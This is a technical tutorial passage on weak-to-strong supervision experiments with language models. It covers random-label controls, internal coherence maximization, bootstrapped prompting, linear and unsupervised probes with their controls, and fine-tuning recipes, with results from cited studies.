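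The best number of examples depends on the task, so it is best to test several. On Alpaca, where the model judges which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, Shrivastava and colleagues found that one randomly labelled example gave a result within a point of that for correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, a school-maths dataset, adding correctly labelled examples kept helping up to 16.

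### Why random labels can help

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) first reported that labels may hardly matter, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, the largest being the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones generally lowered scores by no more than five points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

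They then changed other parts of the examples. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered the scores of most of the models they tested by 3–16 points. Using random English words as the labels lowered scores by 5–16 points under the usual way of scoring. A model evidently learns from the examples what sort of text to expect, which answers are possible and how questions and answers are paired. A base model needs this information because it has learned to continue any kind of text, and a lone question could come from an exam, a forum or a joke. Random labels cannot teach the model which answers are right, but once the task is clear, it can answer from what it learned in pretraining.

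Kossen and colleagues disagreed that labels barely matter. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks with every number of examples that would fit. Wherever prompting with correct labels beat guessing, random labels nearly always lowered the probability of the right answer. They suggest four reasons why the earlier study missed this:

- It measured only final answers, while probabilities are more sensitive.
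- It mostly used 16 examples, and the damage grows with more.
- It included only one model above 20 billion parameters, and larger models respond more to labels.
- Some of its models may have been close to guessing on some tasks, which leaves little to lose.

They also showed that labels in a prompt can teach a model something new. Given examples of private messages from two of the researchers, models learned to tell which researcher had written a message. The models could not have seen those messages in pretraining.

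Consistently wrong labels have a different effect from random ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that a random-label test still counts the true answer as correct, while a flipped-label test requires the model to follow the swap. Models are bad at this when the swap contradicts what they learned in pretraining. Kossen and colleagues found that the models' performance stops improving as examples are added, and *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone performs very poorly with flipped labels while fine-tuning does much better. This weakness could be useful under weak supervision, because a model that resists flipped labels should also be slower to pick up a supervisor's consistent mistakes.

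### Running the random-label control

The control keeps the same examples, order and template, but shuffles the weak labels among the examples. This preserves the balance of labels and removes only the link between each example and its label. Short prompts need many shuffles because a single shuffle can happen to make every label correct or every label wrong. With two true claims, two false ones and two labels of each kind, each of these outcomes has a one in six chance.

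Any comparison that includes few-shot prompting needs a random-label control. Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 51% on GSM8K. Four examples with random labels raised accuracy to about 61%, where it levelled off, and 16 examples with clean labels raised it to about 68%. More than half of the 17-point gain therefore required no information from the labels.

If a prompt with weak labels scored 65% on this task, it would recover 14 of 17 points (82%) measured from the zero-shot score, or 4 of 7 points (57%) measured from the random-label score. The second figure better measures what the weak labels contributed. If the weak-label prompt scored below the random-label one, the labels would be misleading the model.

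Random labels do not always help. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested them on two tasks with 28 and 77 classes, measuring F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over classes. Llama 3 8B averaged 21.4% without examples, 29.1% with 16 correctly labelled examples and 2.5% with 16 randomly labelled ones. This is not surprising, since a random label is right half the time in a yes/no task but only one time in 28 or 77 here. On 17 ordinary classification tasks, random labels closed about 60% of the gap with eight examples but 15% with 16, so a control run with one number of examples can't replace a control run with another.

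### Internal coherence maximization

The experimenter can also ask the student to produce its own labels. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) is the search procedure that Wen and colleagues used for this. It scores a set of labels by

*U* = *α* × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where *α* sets the weight of the first term. To find each log-probability, the procedure puts all the other labelled examples in a prompt and checks how strongly the model predicts the label in question. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as the ban on accepting two different answers to one maths problem.

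Without such rules, the search could end up giving every example the same label, since a prompt full of "True" makes another "True" easy to predict. This almost always happened on Alpaca when Wen and colleagues removed the rules.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds the set one label at a time:

1. Give eight random examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, favouring unlabelled ones that the rules connect to examples already in the set.
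3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the best.
5. Accept the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, accept it with probability exp(Δ/*T*), where Δ is the change in *U*, and return to step 2.

The temperature, *T*, starts at 10 and falls slowly. A change that lowers *U* by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at first and about a 21% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting more of these changes early on helps the search escape a poor start. The search can also correct earlier mistakes because it can revisit examples.

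Wen and colleagues report that models trained on ICM labels scored 77.0% on GSM8K and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models trained on clean labels scored 78.1% and 92.0%. On Alpaca, training on ICM labels gave 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for labels from human annotators. However, when the team trained a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to judge chatbot replies, it did better on average with 5,000 high-quality human labels than with ICM labels.

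To check whether the models just tolerated label noise, the team randomly flipped some clean labels until the set was as inaccurate as the ICM labels. Prompts with ICM labels did substantially better than prompts with the flipped set. This seems to contradict the weak-to-strong result, where random errors did less harm than a supervisor's, but the ICM errors came from the student itself. They probably fit its existing concept of the task, whereas random errors make it harder to infer what the examples have in common.

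Attempts to replicate ICM's results have had mixed success, which is a reason to treat those results with caution. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code with the original settings, which they confirmed with Wen and colleagues. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog-post task, it reached about 65% and then slipped to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have required clean labels to identify it. Other researchers told them of similar problems, but a member of the original team had replicated the findings on another model with separate code. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, but this is a different task and does not settle whether the original results hold up.

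The TruthfulQA result has a separate problem, which is that its consistency rule used the true labels. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as forbidding two different answers from both being true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, it instead required all answers to a question with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government. The rule ties together London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which are all marked false, so a model that correctly labels London false gets the other three right as well. This leak may not explain the whole result, since Wen and colleagues found only moderately worse performance on TruthfulQA without the rule.

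ICM is also slow. Each step needs a pass through the model for every example labelled so far, so the total number of passes grows with the square of the number of labels. At one step per label, 256 labels need about 33,000 passes and 1,000 labels need about 500,000. In practice, ICM took two to four steps per label. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end GPUs.

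### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that simpler methods could do most of the same work. They used the same four datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for Alpaca, TruthfulQA and the blog posts. Their main method was bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next:

1. Collect zero-shot answers to a random part of the training set.
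2. Put eight of these in a prompt, half labelled "True" and half "False", and have the model label another part of the training set.
3. Use 128 of the new labels as examples in the prompts for the test questions.

In the strongest version, they also made the labels consistent after each round. For a maths problem with several proposed solutions, they found the highest-scoring solution. If its score was above zero, they labelled it and any solution with the same final answer "True", and the rest "False". Otherwise they labelled all the solutions "False". They did not correct the test answers this way, because someone using the method may have only one solution to judge.

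They also fine-tuned models on labels from the same methods. The model labelled 512 examples and trained on them, and the updated model then labelled the next 512. The table shows what share of the gap to clean labels each approach closed on GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA.

| Source of the labels | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

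In the first row, the prompts contained random labels, but the fine-tuned models learned from the answers that such prompts produced. Each column has its own ceiling, so the table does not show that fine-tuning draws out more capability than prompting. GSM8K and Alpaca are better evidence for the second row because the TruthfulQA results use the same leaky consistency rule as ICM.

The effect of bootstrapping varied by dataset. On Alpaca, random labels already closed nearly all the gap, so bootstrapping added little. On GSM8K, accuracy didn't improve much until at least the second round. On the blog posts, random labels pushed accuracy below the zero-shot score, but a single round of bootstrapping matched correctly labelled examples. Using only the model's most confident answers helped on TruthfulQA in the first round but had little advantage after that. For fine-tuning on GSM8K and Alpaca,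 zero-shot answers that the researchers had made consistent were almost as good as clean labels.

Bootstrapping is also much cheaper than ICM. Labelling 1,000 examples with prompts of up to 128 examples took about 40 minutes.

It does need starting examples that are related to the question. Liu, Chao and colleagues had earlier used a similar method that began with random labels and kept the most confident answers. On GSM8K, it recovered from examples whose reasoning was jumbled or wrong, but when the examples had nothing to do with the question, accuracy began at 3.9% and was below 3% after four rounds. Their method sometimes beat correctly labelled examples, which they put down to a better choice of examples. A fair ceiling would therefore use correctly labelled examples that are equally well chosen.

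Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the improvement without correct labels comes from pretraining. They say that bootstrapping and ICM both search, roughly, for the set of answers that the pretrained model finds most probable when taken together. They prove that favouring such sets gives the best guarantee of accuracy among a family of similar methods, provided that the model's expectations are close to the truth. The proof covers the case with some correct labels, and its extension to the case with none is a conjecture. Their account also implies that the search will fail when the model's most coherent view of a task is wrong.

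The near-perfect recovery also depended on small training sets. Wen and colleagues had trained on about 2,000 examples, but GSM8K and Alpaca have far more. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set to about 30,000, fine-tuning on clean labels improved by around 10 points. The methods without clean labels improved less, and usually not at all. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented this drop but did not produce the gain seen with clean labels.

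They think the larger runs probably taught the model something new, which no elicitation method could match. Whatever the reason, PGR depends on how much data the ceiling model receives. If a method takes a model from 50% to 77% and the ceiling is 78%, it recovers 96% of the gap. If more data raises the ceiling to 88%, the same method recovers 71%.

Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their conditions were ideal. The classes were roughly balanced, every example had an objective answer, and no other feature stood out more than the truth. The same group later found that such methods did significantly worse when there were distracting features.

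### Hundreds of examples with noisy labels

Newer models accept prompts long enough for hundreds or thousands of examples, so an experimenter can use nearly as many weak labels in a prompt as in fine-tuning. Bertsch and colleagues found that prompting needs less data than fine-tuning to do well, though fine-tuning can outperform it when there is more data.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. Selecting examples carefully was rarely better than drawing them at random, and their order made no clear difference. The researchers also replaced the answers in some examples with answers from others. Performance held up well while fewer than about a quarter of the examples were wrong, then fell noticeably. It fell most steeply on unfamiliar tasks, such as translating English into Bemba or Ewe, where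 the model presumably had to learn more from the examples. A supervisor with 70% accuracy would be past that threshold, since 30% of its labels are wrong, although its errors may not have the same effect as random swaps.

When human labels are scarce, a model can label examples to fill a long prompt. *MAPLE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with a small labelled set and had a model label the unlabelled examples most closely related to it. It then chose the examples most relevant to each test question, and reports better performance than with competing ways of choosing what to label. Adding examples without labels gave only small and unstable gains. The quality of the added examples still matters in long prompts. When the Gemini study added model-written examples, translation scores improved only after the researchers removed the worse half.

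*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) describes a method between prompting and fine-tuning. The method trains the model's stored representation of the examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. It did better than ordinary prompting in tests with up to 75% of the labels corrupted. Because it trains on the labels, it belongs with fine-tuning in a comparison and needs the same checks for errors copied from the labels.

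Long prompts can also fail because of their length. In the Gemini study, performance generally dropped once examples filled more than a quarter of the context window, even when the extra examples were repeats. If a prompt with 1,000 weak labels does worse than one with 100, the cause may be length rather than bad labels. Running the clean-label prompt at both lengths would show whether length alone produces the drop.

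## Running the linear-probe test on frozen activations

Prompt length doesn't limit how many labelled examples a linear probe can use, because each example goes through the model on its own. The experimenter can record the activations once and fit any number of probes to them. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) reports that recording activations for up to 500 examples and fitting a probe takes under a minute on one GPU.

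### Fitting the probe

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Put each training example into the same template as in the prompting test.
2. Run the frozen student on it and record the activations, *h*, at one layer and one token.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the weak labels, with a penalty on large weights.
4. Score the test examples and compare the scores with the clean labels.

The probe gives each example a probability of being positive, *p* = σ(*w·h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* to minimise

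−(1/*n*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²,

where the sum runs over the *n* training examples and *y* is the weak label, either 0 or 1. The first term is small when the probe gives the weak labels high probabilities. The second is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a constant, λ.

The penalty matters because each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token. With fewer labels than that, a probe without a penalty can normally fit every label exactly, including the wrong ones. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, makes the probe rely more on patterns that many examples share.

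Galatolo and Beloucif suggest starting with a layer between the middle of the model and two-thirds of the way through, since probe accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers of the models they tested. Choosing the layer by its accuracy on clean labels would give the probe help that the other methods may not get. Probes usually use the last token's activations, because by then the model has processed the whole text. Averaging over all the tokens of a chatbot's reply worked about as well, but including the user's prompt in the average hid the difference between good and bad replies.

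The template affects probes as well as prompts. *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, on 11 classification tasks with four labelled examples per class. Logistic regression on the activations averaged 53.6% for the bare text, 58.0% when a template described the task, and 63.5% when the prompt also contained one labelled example of each class. Few-shot prompting averaged 63.2%. A probe on bare text could therefore do worse than prompting simply because the input didn't indicate the task. Adding labelled examples to the input makes the method a hybrid of prompting and probing, so a comparison should report it separately. Cho and colleagues found that this hybrid, like prompting, can be sensitive to the choice of examples.

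### Contrast pairs

Activations encode a lot besides the answer, such as the text's subject and style. Contrast pairs remove much of this. The experimenter runs each statement through the model twice, once with "Yes" appended as the answer and once with "No", and compares the two sets of activations.

A simplified model shows how this works. Suppose that the activations are

*φ*⁺ = *c* + *u* + *tv* with "Yes" appended, and

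*φ*⁻ = *c* − *u* − *tv* with "No" appended.

Here *c* is the content of the statement, *u* is the effect of the appended word, and *v* is the direction that represents truth. The number *t* is 1 if "Yes" is the right answer and −1 if "No" is. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation gives 2*u* + 2*tv*. This cancels the content but leaves the effect of the word, which may be much larger than the effect of truth.

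*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". If half of the statements are true, the two averages differ only by the effect of the word, and the difference within each pair becomes 2*tv*. A probe can then use the differences in place of *h*.

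The subtraction can remove too much if the training set is unbalanced. When every training statement is true, truth is part of the average, so subtracting the average removes it along with the word. Canavan and colleagues found that unsupervised probes got much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions. By the same reasoning, training only on incorrect solutions should be just as harmful, but probes trained that way did at least as well as those trained on balanced data. The simplified model evidently doesn't fully describe real activations.

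### Probes that need no labels

Contrast pairs also make it possible to find a direction without any labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced, uses the fact that exactly one of the two answers must be right. The probe gives each half of a pair a probability of being true, *p*⁺ or *p*⁻, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

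The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 50% to everything, so the second term encourages confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Answering 50% to both gives a loss of 0 + 0.25, while answering 90% and 10% gives 0 + 0.01. The first term is still needed because, with the second alone, a probe could call both answers false. At test time, the probability of "Yes" is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. Training can get stuck in a poor solution, so the researchers ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

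A simpler method computes the first principal component of the pair differences, the direction along which they vary most. In the simplified model this is *v*, since nothing else remains. In real activations, it is the truth direction only if truth causes more variation than anything else. CCS relies on a similar assumption. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that mean subtraction removes the most salient difference between the two halves of a pair, but the next most salient one may not be knowledge.

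Burns, Ye and colleagues tested both methods on ten datasets. Across five models, all from 2022 or earlier, CCS averaged 71.2% and the principal component 70.1%. Zero-shot prompting reached 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and logistic regression with clean labels reached 83.7%. CCS therefore recovered about 24% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and logistic regression.

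The researchers also put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. The zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall. The probe seems to recover correct answers even when the model outputs false ones. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so accuracy may have dropped just because the extra text was unfamiliar.

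Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true", since swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves the CCS loss unchanged. A few weak labels are enough to choose the orientation. If a probe is 80% accurate, the labels are 70% accurate, and their errors are independent, the correctly oriented probe agrees with 62% of the labels. A majority vote over 51 labels then picks the right orientation about 96% of the time.

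### How a probe can beat its labels

A probe trained on weak labels can be more accurate than the labels because it cannot represent every pattern of errors. In this simple case, the probe multiplies one activation, which equals the true answer, by a single weight with no offset. The supervisor mislabels the fourth example.

| Example | Activation and true answer | Weak label | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
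| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The weight that minimises the squared difference from the weak labels is 0.5. The wrong label has made the probe less confident, but all four of its outputs have the correct sign.

The example is a case of the link between improvement and disagreement that Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Written as a bound, it is

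student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement,

where each quantity is an average squared difference, and disagreement is the difference between the student's outputs and the supervisor's. In the example, the supervisor's error is 2²/4 = 1. The disagreement is (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²)/4 = 0.75. The student's error is therefore at most 0.25, and in this case it is exactly 0.25.

The result makes four assumptions:

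- The outputs are numbers, and squared error measures the mistakes.
- The activations are fixed, and the functions that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. Linear functions satisfy this.
- One of those functions gives the true answer.
- The student finds the function that best fits the supervisor over all the data and not only in a sample.

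The proof is geometric and requires no assumptions about the supervisor. The student is the point in the set closest to the supervisor, and the true answer is also in the set. Moving from the student towards the true answer cannot reduce the distance to the supervisor, so the lines from the student to the true answer and to the supervisor form an angle of at least 90°. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the true answer is at least the squared distance from the supervisor to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the true answer.

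Now suppose that only the fourth example has long working, and that the student has a second activation that is 1 for long working and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 and 2, the probe reproduces all four weak labels, including the wrong one, so the disagreement is zero and the student is no more accurate than its supervisor. A richer representation can therefore make a student worse at correcting its supervisor's mistakes if it contains the features that trigger them.

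The third and fourth assumptions rarely hold exactly. If the best available function still has an error of ε, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to √ε. Training on *n* labels adds a term that shrinks only as *n*^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. In experiments on predicting molecular properties, the improvement closely matched the disagreement. But on one dataset, the supervisor's error minus the disagreement was negative for four of the eight supervisors. An error can't be negative, so the extra terms must have been large.

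Disagreement also doesn't prove improvement. When the researchers swapped the strong and weak models, the disagreement matched the accuracy the student lost. Li and Cai show that a linear student with no penalty beats its supervisor exactly when the error it filters out exceeds the error it would have with clean labels. They also show that a penalised probe can occasionally exceed the ceiling set by clean labels, because the penalty shrinks its outputs and errors in the weak labels can partly cancel this shrinkage.

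The bound doesn't cover the logistic regression in the recipe above, because averaging two logistic curves doesn't generally give another logistic curve, so these probes don't form a convex set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves a similar result for classification, but changes the training in two ways. The student is a weighted average of many logistic probes, 100 in some experiments, and the loss measures the difference between student and supervisor in the reverse of the usual direction. For an ordinary logistic probe, the theory explains why it might beat its labels but does not guarantee that it will.

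### Which errors get through

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) works out which of its supervisor's mistakes a student model inherits. It divides each model's representation into a principal part, which a training sample captures reliably, and a remainder that behaves roughly like noise. The supervisor's mistakes come mainly from what its principal part cannot express, and the student repeats the mistakes that its own principal part can express.

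In the worked example, the true answer varies around zero with a variance of 1. The supervisor's main feature is 60% signal and 40% noise, so it learns to predict 0.6 times the true answer, plus some noise. Its error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from this shrinkage and 0.24 from the noise. The student's main activation is the true answer, so it can reproduce the shrinkage but not the noise, and its error is 0.16. The disagreement between student and supervisor is 0.24, exactly what the bound allows.

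The student in this example also has very many small random activations, which it uses to fit the weak labels almost perfectly in training. Its disagreement with the supervisor is close to zero on the training data and 0.24 on new data, so anyone using disagreement as a diagnostic should measure it on held-out data. Memorising wrong labels is harmless here because the random activations have almost no effect on new examples. It would do harm if the errors followed something the student represents strongly, such as the length of the working.

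The student's error here is the square of the supervisor's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives the same relationship for networks with a random first layer and a trained second layer, but only for certain target functions. With other targets or stopping times, the student's improvement over the supervisor can be smaller or vanish.

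Xue and colleagues turned their theory into a measure of how much the student can express that the supervisor cannot. It requires no task labels and correlated strongly with the student's error in tests with dozens of language models, including some with full fine-tuning. This is compatible with Li and Cai's proof that unlabelled data cannot show how much error a student will inherit, because Xue and colleagues also assume they know how the supervisor learned, and hence what sort of mistakes it makes. Li and Cai agree that such knowledge narrows the problem. That knowledge is not available for human annotators, who have no activations to record.

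### What a probe score shows

A high probe score on held-out data shows that a linear function of the activations predicts the answer, but not that the model uses this information. For example, Galatolo and Beloucif asked Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, which of two chatbot replies was better. Its accuracy on three datasets was between 49.6% and 50.2%, and optimising the prompt barely helped. A probe on the same model's activations, trained on 500 labelled pairs, reached 57.7%, 75.3% and 62.1%. To find out whether the model uses the direction a probe finds, the experimenter would have to alter the activations along that direction and see whether the answers change.

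A probe that scores well may have learned the task from its labels instead of drawing out a capability the model already had. If the activations record which words are in the text, a probe can learn which words tend to go with a positive label, even if the model has no concept of the task. A low score is ambiguous too, since the information could be in another layer or in a form that no linear function can extract.

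*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for how much a probe can learn by itself. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had an arbitrary tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

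| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural-network probe was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising, though the linear probe also memorised a good deal. A suitable L2 penalty or fewer training examples could improve the selectivity of neural-network probes. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not improve it consistently. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4.

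The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, the prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one, although the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective probe. The paper questions the assumption that a representation contains no information about random labels. If the representation identifies each word, it already contains most of what the control task requires, so a high control score is not entirely due to the probe.

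### Adapting the controls to weak labels

Shuffling the labels is less informative here than in the prompting test. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the labels ten times, trained a probe each time and averaged the results. But when the test examples are new and the labels are random, even a very flexible probe should score about 50% on a balanced yes/no task. The shuffles mainly show how far a score can differ from 50% by chance. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem because the same words appear in training and testing.

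Whole statements seldom repeat, so the control needs some other feature that examples share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in the model's written reasoning. Its probes predicted which activations from that reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The paper used two controls with the same penalty as the real probe. One gave all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

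With weak labels, the experimenter can train a control probe on labels shuffled within groups of examples that share a feature the supervisor might rely on, such as length or topic. If the probe trained on the original weak labels does no better than the control on clean test labels, it may have learned only a pattern in that feature, such as that long solutions tend to be wrong.

Canavan and colleagues included a probe with a random direction as a further control. If it scores nearly as well as the trained probe, most of the trained probe's score comes from the contrast pairs and the mean subtraction. It is best to draw many random directions and orient each by the same rule as the trained probe.

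The other control fits the same kind of probe to the activations of a weaker model, ideally the supervisor. A linear probe on the activations that produce the supervisor's answers can usually come close to reproducing those answers, so any advantage of the student's probe reflects what the student's representation adds. If the two probes score the same, the result is not evidence of a capability specific to the student. An untrained network with the same architecture provides an even lower baseline, because its activations contain information about the text but nothing learned in pretraining.

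### Spreading a few labels over many examples

A probe can also produce labels for another method. Galatolo and Beloucif trained one on 500 pairs of chatbot replies labelled with human preferences, used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs, and fine-tuned a model on the resulting data. The probe took as input the last token's activations from three layers just after the middle of the model. For each new pair, it labelled the reply it scored higher as the better one.

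On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the probe agreed with the original labels 57–62% of the time. Human annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time, so there was little room to do better. The researchers also compared models trained on the probe's labels with models trained directly on the 500 human labels, using another language model as the judge. Training on the probe's labels gave better results for four of the five models. For the largest, Qwen 3 14B, the version trained on the probe's labels won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%. Training directly on human labels took between 1,000 and 2,500 labels to match training on the probe's labels.

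The choice of model to probe may also matter. On PRISM, a set of preferences from people in many countries, preferred and rejected replies had clearly different average activations in the pretrained model, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the version its developers had trained to be a helpful assistant. If the labels come from people whose preferences differ from those the developers trained for, the pretrained model may be better to probe.

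Smaller models sometimes judged replies poorly when prompted but still had useful activations, whereas larger models could often judge well from a prompt alone. Qwen 3 14B picked the preferred reply 90% of the time on one dataset without a probe, though it did no better than chance on HH-RLHF. A probe is therefore most useful where prompting fails, and the experimenter should test prompting first.

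In this setup the probe is the weak supervisor, and the fine-tuned model can learn its mistakes. Qwen 3 0.6B trained on the probe's labels with DPO, a common method for training on preference pairs, won or tied only 37% of comparisons against the same model trained on 50,000 human labels. Label smoothing, which treats every label as somewhat uncertain, raised this to 67%.

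## Running the fine-tuning test without copying the supervisor's errors

A linear probe can only combine features the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning can change those features, so it can give answers that no probe could, but it can also learn mistakes that a probe could not represent.

### The recipe

A fine-tuning run on a yes/no task goes as follows:

1. Put each training example into the same template as in the prompting test and attach its weak label.
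2. Choose which weights to train and where to read the answer.
3. Run a small batch of examples through the model, compare its probabilities with the weak labels, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference.
4. Repeat for a few epochs (passes through the training set), using weakly labelled validation examples to decide when to stop.
5. Score the student on clean test labels, then train a fresh copy on clean labels with the same settings to get the ceiling.

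The most direct choice in step 2 is to train every weight. A cheaper option is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, write the new version of a weight matrix as

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*.

Here *W*₀ is the pretrained *q*-by-*s* matrix, *B* is a *q*-by-*r* matrix, and *A* is an *r*-by-*s* matrix. The rank, *r*, is much smaller than *q* or *s*. With a rank of 8 and a 4,096-by-4,096 pretrained matrix, *A* and *B* together hold about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*₀. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained model.

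Burns and colleagues tried LoRA at a range of ranks and found no improvement over training all the weights, even though LoRA adds so few trainable weights that it might seem less likely to copy the supervisor's errors. Stronger weight penalties and dropout didn't help much either, though the researchers did not fully tune any of these methods. The main reason to use LoRA is that it needs less memory.

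The experimenter also has to decide which outputs to read the answer from. A language model's last layer scores every token in its vocabulary. For the language tasks, the OpenAI team replaced this layer with a two-output head, initialized with the old layer's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". If the template asks for a 0 or a 1, the difference between the two outputs starts at log P("1") − log P("0"). This is the zero-shot score from the prompting test, so any later change in the score is due to training.

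A head with random weights discards this starting point and may also damage the model's features. In Tomihari and Sato's analysis of early training, the features change in proportion to the learning rate and to the gap between the labels and the model's predictions, and the head's weights determine the direction of the change. With a random head, the gaps are large and the directions are arbitrary. One remedy is to fit a linear probe first and use it as the initial head for fine-tuning. This makes the gaps smaller, and because the probe's weights tend to be large, a small change in the features is enough to change the answer. Burns and colleagues got no benefit from this with weak labels, perhaps because the "0" and "1" weights were already a good starting point.

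Instead of adding a new head, an experimenter can keep the whole vocabulary and train the model to produce the answer word. This simplifies the comparison with prompting, because the same formula scores both methods. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) compares fine-tuning with and without a new head on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, keeping the other training settings the same. An experimenter who wants to know whether the head matters should run both versions with the other settings fixed too.

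The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) used 0.00001 for most of its models and 0.00005 for two small GPT-2 models on two datasets, while EleutherAI used 0.00008 for its student with rank-8 LoRA. These are reasonable starting points, but the best rate depends on the model, the batch size and whether training changes all the weights.

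### What plain fine-tuning recovered in 2023

Burns and colleagues applied the recipe to base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They tested it on 22 language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and on chess puzzles, where the student had to name the best move. They also tested it on reward modelling, which meant predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The model gave each reply a score, and σ(second score − first score) was the predicted probability that people preferred the second.

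| Task | Training | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 2 epochs, batches of 32 | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | 5 epochs, batches of 32 | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | 1 epoch, batches of 220 | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% |

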